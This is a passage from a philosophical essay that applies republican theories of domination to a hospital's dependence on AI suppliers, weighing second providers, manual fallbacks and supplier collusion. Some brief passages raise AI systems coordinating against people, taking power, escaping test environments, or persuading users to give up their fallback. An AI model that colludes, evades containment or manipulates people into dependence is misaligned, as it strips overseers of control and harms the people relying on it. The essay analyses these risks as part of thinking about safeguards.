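A second provider might join the first in cutting the hospital off. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, uses this kind of possibility to attack Pettit's whole theory. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere with him alone, though any two could together. Simpson argues that the slave is unfree whether one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse, or all three are kind, because he depends on his masters' goodwill, which Pettit does not accept as protection.

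Pettit relies on citizens to resist a government that turns against them. But Simpson says that people who can unite against a government can also unite against any one person. Everyone in society is exposed to this, even kings and generals, so nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on other people's civic virtue, which includes their willingness to hold back.

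If he is right, neither extra suppliers nor anything else can end the domination of the hospital, because its nurses and its electricity company could also combine against it. A theory that implies domination everywhere would be little help in deciding which safeguards to buy.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a collection of people does not have a power merely because it would have one if its members worked together. They give the example of a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, and two of them might want to. But if neither knows what the other wants and they have no plan for meeting, they cannot act together, and asking around would be risky, so they do not dominate her.

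By contrast, Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will help force him out, so they dominate him even if nobody says a word. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a "capable" team, because its members would know of each other's wish to act and already have a way to do it. The same test answers Simpson's point about citizens. People who are ready to defend a constitution together share norms that make it harder to recruit them for an attack on one person.

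Lovett and Pettit concede that some groups could become able to act together so easily that a person would have reason to fear them. They don't call this domination, but they agree that the risk matters. A hospital should therefore ask how close its suppliers are to being able to act together. Warning signs include suppliers sharing a list of customers to refuse, one supplier owning another, or one renting essential computing power to another. Suppliers may have good reasons to warn each other about dangerous users, but they could use the same channel to exclude a customer they merely disliked.

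The hospital has an advantage over Simpson's slave, whom any two of his three masters could harm. Every supplier able to take over the work would have to join in cutting the hospital off from AI, and any that stayed out would gain a customer. Rivalry worked this way in 2026. When OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor, a founder of Anthropic promised Cursor more computing power. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. But both customers were unusually valuable, and companies might not compete as eagerly for a small clinic.

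A government can stop all the companies it controls without any agreement between them. The hospital is then under a single power, the state, so Simpson's puzzle does not arise. Competition law can prevent companies from combining, which Lovett, Pettit and Taylor would all welcome, but it does not protect against the government that enforces it.

AI systems might also act together. Bales suggests that this would depend on whether they could reason about cooperation, whether people had anything to offer them, and whether they could cooperate better with each other than with people. Some systems might instead protect people from other systems, although people would then depend on the goodwill of their protectors. Operators can make cooperation harder by keeping systems from exchanging messages, but isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments. Copies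 of one model might not need to exchange messages if each could predict what the others would do, though this is speculative.

AI systems can also refuse the same work without coordinating. But no combination of AI suppliers or systems could take away the radiologists' ability to read scans, and a model running on the hospital's machines could not easily join a boycott.

### One hospital's exit and a whole country's

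Each hospital group may be able to leave its supplier even though they could not all leave at once. Imagine a country with 100 hospital groups like the one in the example. Supplier A serves 60 of them, and suppliers B and C serve 20 each. B and C could each take on ten more groups within a day, so any one of A's customers can leave. But if A stopped its service, 60 groups would be competing for 20 places.

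The table compares giving those places to the first 20 groups with sharing the spare capacity equally. With equal sharing, each group gets about 333 AI reports a day. Its radiologists spend a third of their time checking these reports and the rest reading about 267 scans by hand.

| | First 20 groups take all the places | All 60 groups share equally |
|---|---|---|
| Groups back to normal | 20 | 0 |
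| Scans read per day in each other group | 400 | 600 |
| Time until their backlog passes 3,000 | 5 days | 7.5 days |
| Scans read per day by all 60 groups | 36,000 | 36,000 |

Sharing doesn't increase the number of scans read, but it gives the groups that would have missed out another two and a half days. Somebody would need the authority to impose it, because the first 20 groups would be better off keeping their places.

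Separate audits of each group could miss the problem, because only someone who could see every contract would notice it. If B and C had each sold 30 groups a reserved place, all 60 groups could show an auditor a valid contract, but two-thirds of the contracts would fail on the day the groups needed them.

The shortage also gives A power while its service is running. Suppose it charges each group £1 million a year, or £60 million in total, then raises the price by 60%. If 20 groups leave, the other 40 pay £64 million between them, so A earns more than before. Any one group could have left, but A can exploit the fact that most of them cannot leave together. Its power would last until B and C expanded or a new supplier entered the market.

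Skilled people are harder to add than computing power. One group would need about 25 radiologists to read scans by hand for 90 days within its limit, and it has ten. It might borrow 15 from its neighbours, but if all 100 groups lost their AI, they would need about 2,500 and the country has only 1,000.

The groups that leave first will probably be the richest and best organised. Taylor discusses this danger using the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that when wealthier families left public schools for private ones, the public schools lost some of the people who pressed most effectively for improvement. Taylor proposes helping the most vulnerable leave as well. For example, a government could pay small hospitals to keep reserve capacity, provided it checked that the capacity existed.

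A country may also be able to stop using AI when a single organisation cannot. A firm that stopped alone might lose business to competitors that kept using it, but a law covering them all would remove that disadvantage, at least against domestic rivals.

### How much a basic fallback is worth

Pettit thinks domination comes in degrees. According to Simpson's summary, its severity depends on how many of a person's choices are exposed to interference, how important those choices are and how easily somebody could interfere with them. A fallback that secures food, power and medical care therefore reduces domination even if people would lose most of AI's other benefits, because it protects the most important choices.

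The hospital example shows why money is a poor measure of whether a safeguard reduces domination. If a group with no second provider adopted the manual procedure, its radiologists would read 400 scans a day instead of 200 during the 60 days it needs to find a replacement. This would cut the cost of a 90-day stop by only about a quarter, but the group could read every urgent scan even with two radiologists ill. Managers who would give in to protect stroke patients might refuse if the threat were only to delay routine scans.

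Simpson rejects the reply that domination by a group is too mild to worry about. He thinks a group can easily interfere and do serious harm, and that the likelihood of this doesn't matter on Pettit's theory. But a fallback reduces the harm that interference would do, so it would make domination less severe even on Simpson's reading of Pettit.

Besides domination, Bales distinguishes two other losses that people might suffer if AI systems took power. They could lose the ability to feed themselves and build good lives (incapacitation), or humanity could lose its influence over the direction of civilisation (disenfranchisement). Farms and clinics that can run without AI protect against incapacitation, but people could still be well fed in a country where AI systems made all the decisions about law, war and the economy. To protect against disenfranchisement, a society would also need officials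 who could draw up a budget unaided and judges who could decide a case from the documents.

Lovett and Pettit suggest that people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without fear or deference caused by the others' power. By this standard, a basic fallback may not be enough. A country that could survive without its AI supplier, but only in poverty, would still have a strong reason to please the supplier.

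### If the AI were kind and reliable

Some people would accept dependence on an AI that had proved kind and reliable. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory by somebody who works on AI safety, discusses a possibility raised in Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, that AI systems sharing human values might one day decide how to distribute resources to people. Amodei acknowledged deep uncertainty about this. If such a system never failed or abused its position, the hospital group's £600,000 a year for safeguards would look like money taken from patients.

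People would find it hard to know whether the AI deserved this trust. A good record is weak evidence about rare events, and even a kind system may change owners, be replaced by a new version, or have to stop because of a government order. The blog's author argues that the United States has lasted because of its checks and balances, though not all its presidents were saints or geniuses, and concludes that no party, including the AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. The analogy leaves open whether people could build checks that work on a system cleverer than they are.

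Luck's idea of a good master gives another reason to keep the safeguards. An AI that wanted people to have as much freedom as possible should want them to be able to manage without it, at least if this were cheap. If a system or supplier discouraged its customers from keeping a fallback, they would have some reason to doubt its kindness. The evidence would be weak, since a kind adviser might also discourage a fallback, believing that the money would save more lives elsewhere.

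The philosophical dispute matters more when a safeguard is expensive. A hospital can justify the manual procedure without accepting Pettit's theory, because the procedure is cheap and also helps in a storm or a cyberattack. A second provider costs £150,000 a year and protects mainly against a trustworthy supplier changing its mind, so it is harder to defend to somebody who rejects the theory. Even Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have to accept becoming an AI's pets, though he thinks they should see this as a threat.

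### Questions to ask about any exit

Anyone who claims that users could always leave an AI service should be able to answer these questions:

- Who could stop the service, and could they stop the alternative as well?
- How long did the switch take when somebody last tried it, and how much work went undone?
- How many users could leave in the same week, and who would decide which of them went first?
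- Would the supplier lose enough to care?
- Which terms do all the alternatives share, and who can overrule them?
- If every supplier refused at once, what could people still do by hand, and for how many days?
- Could the AI alter the fallback, or persuade people to give it up?
- When did a user last refuse something the supplier wanted, and what happened next?
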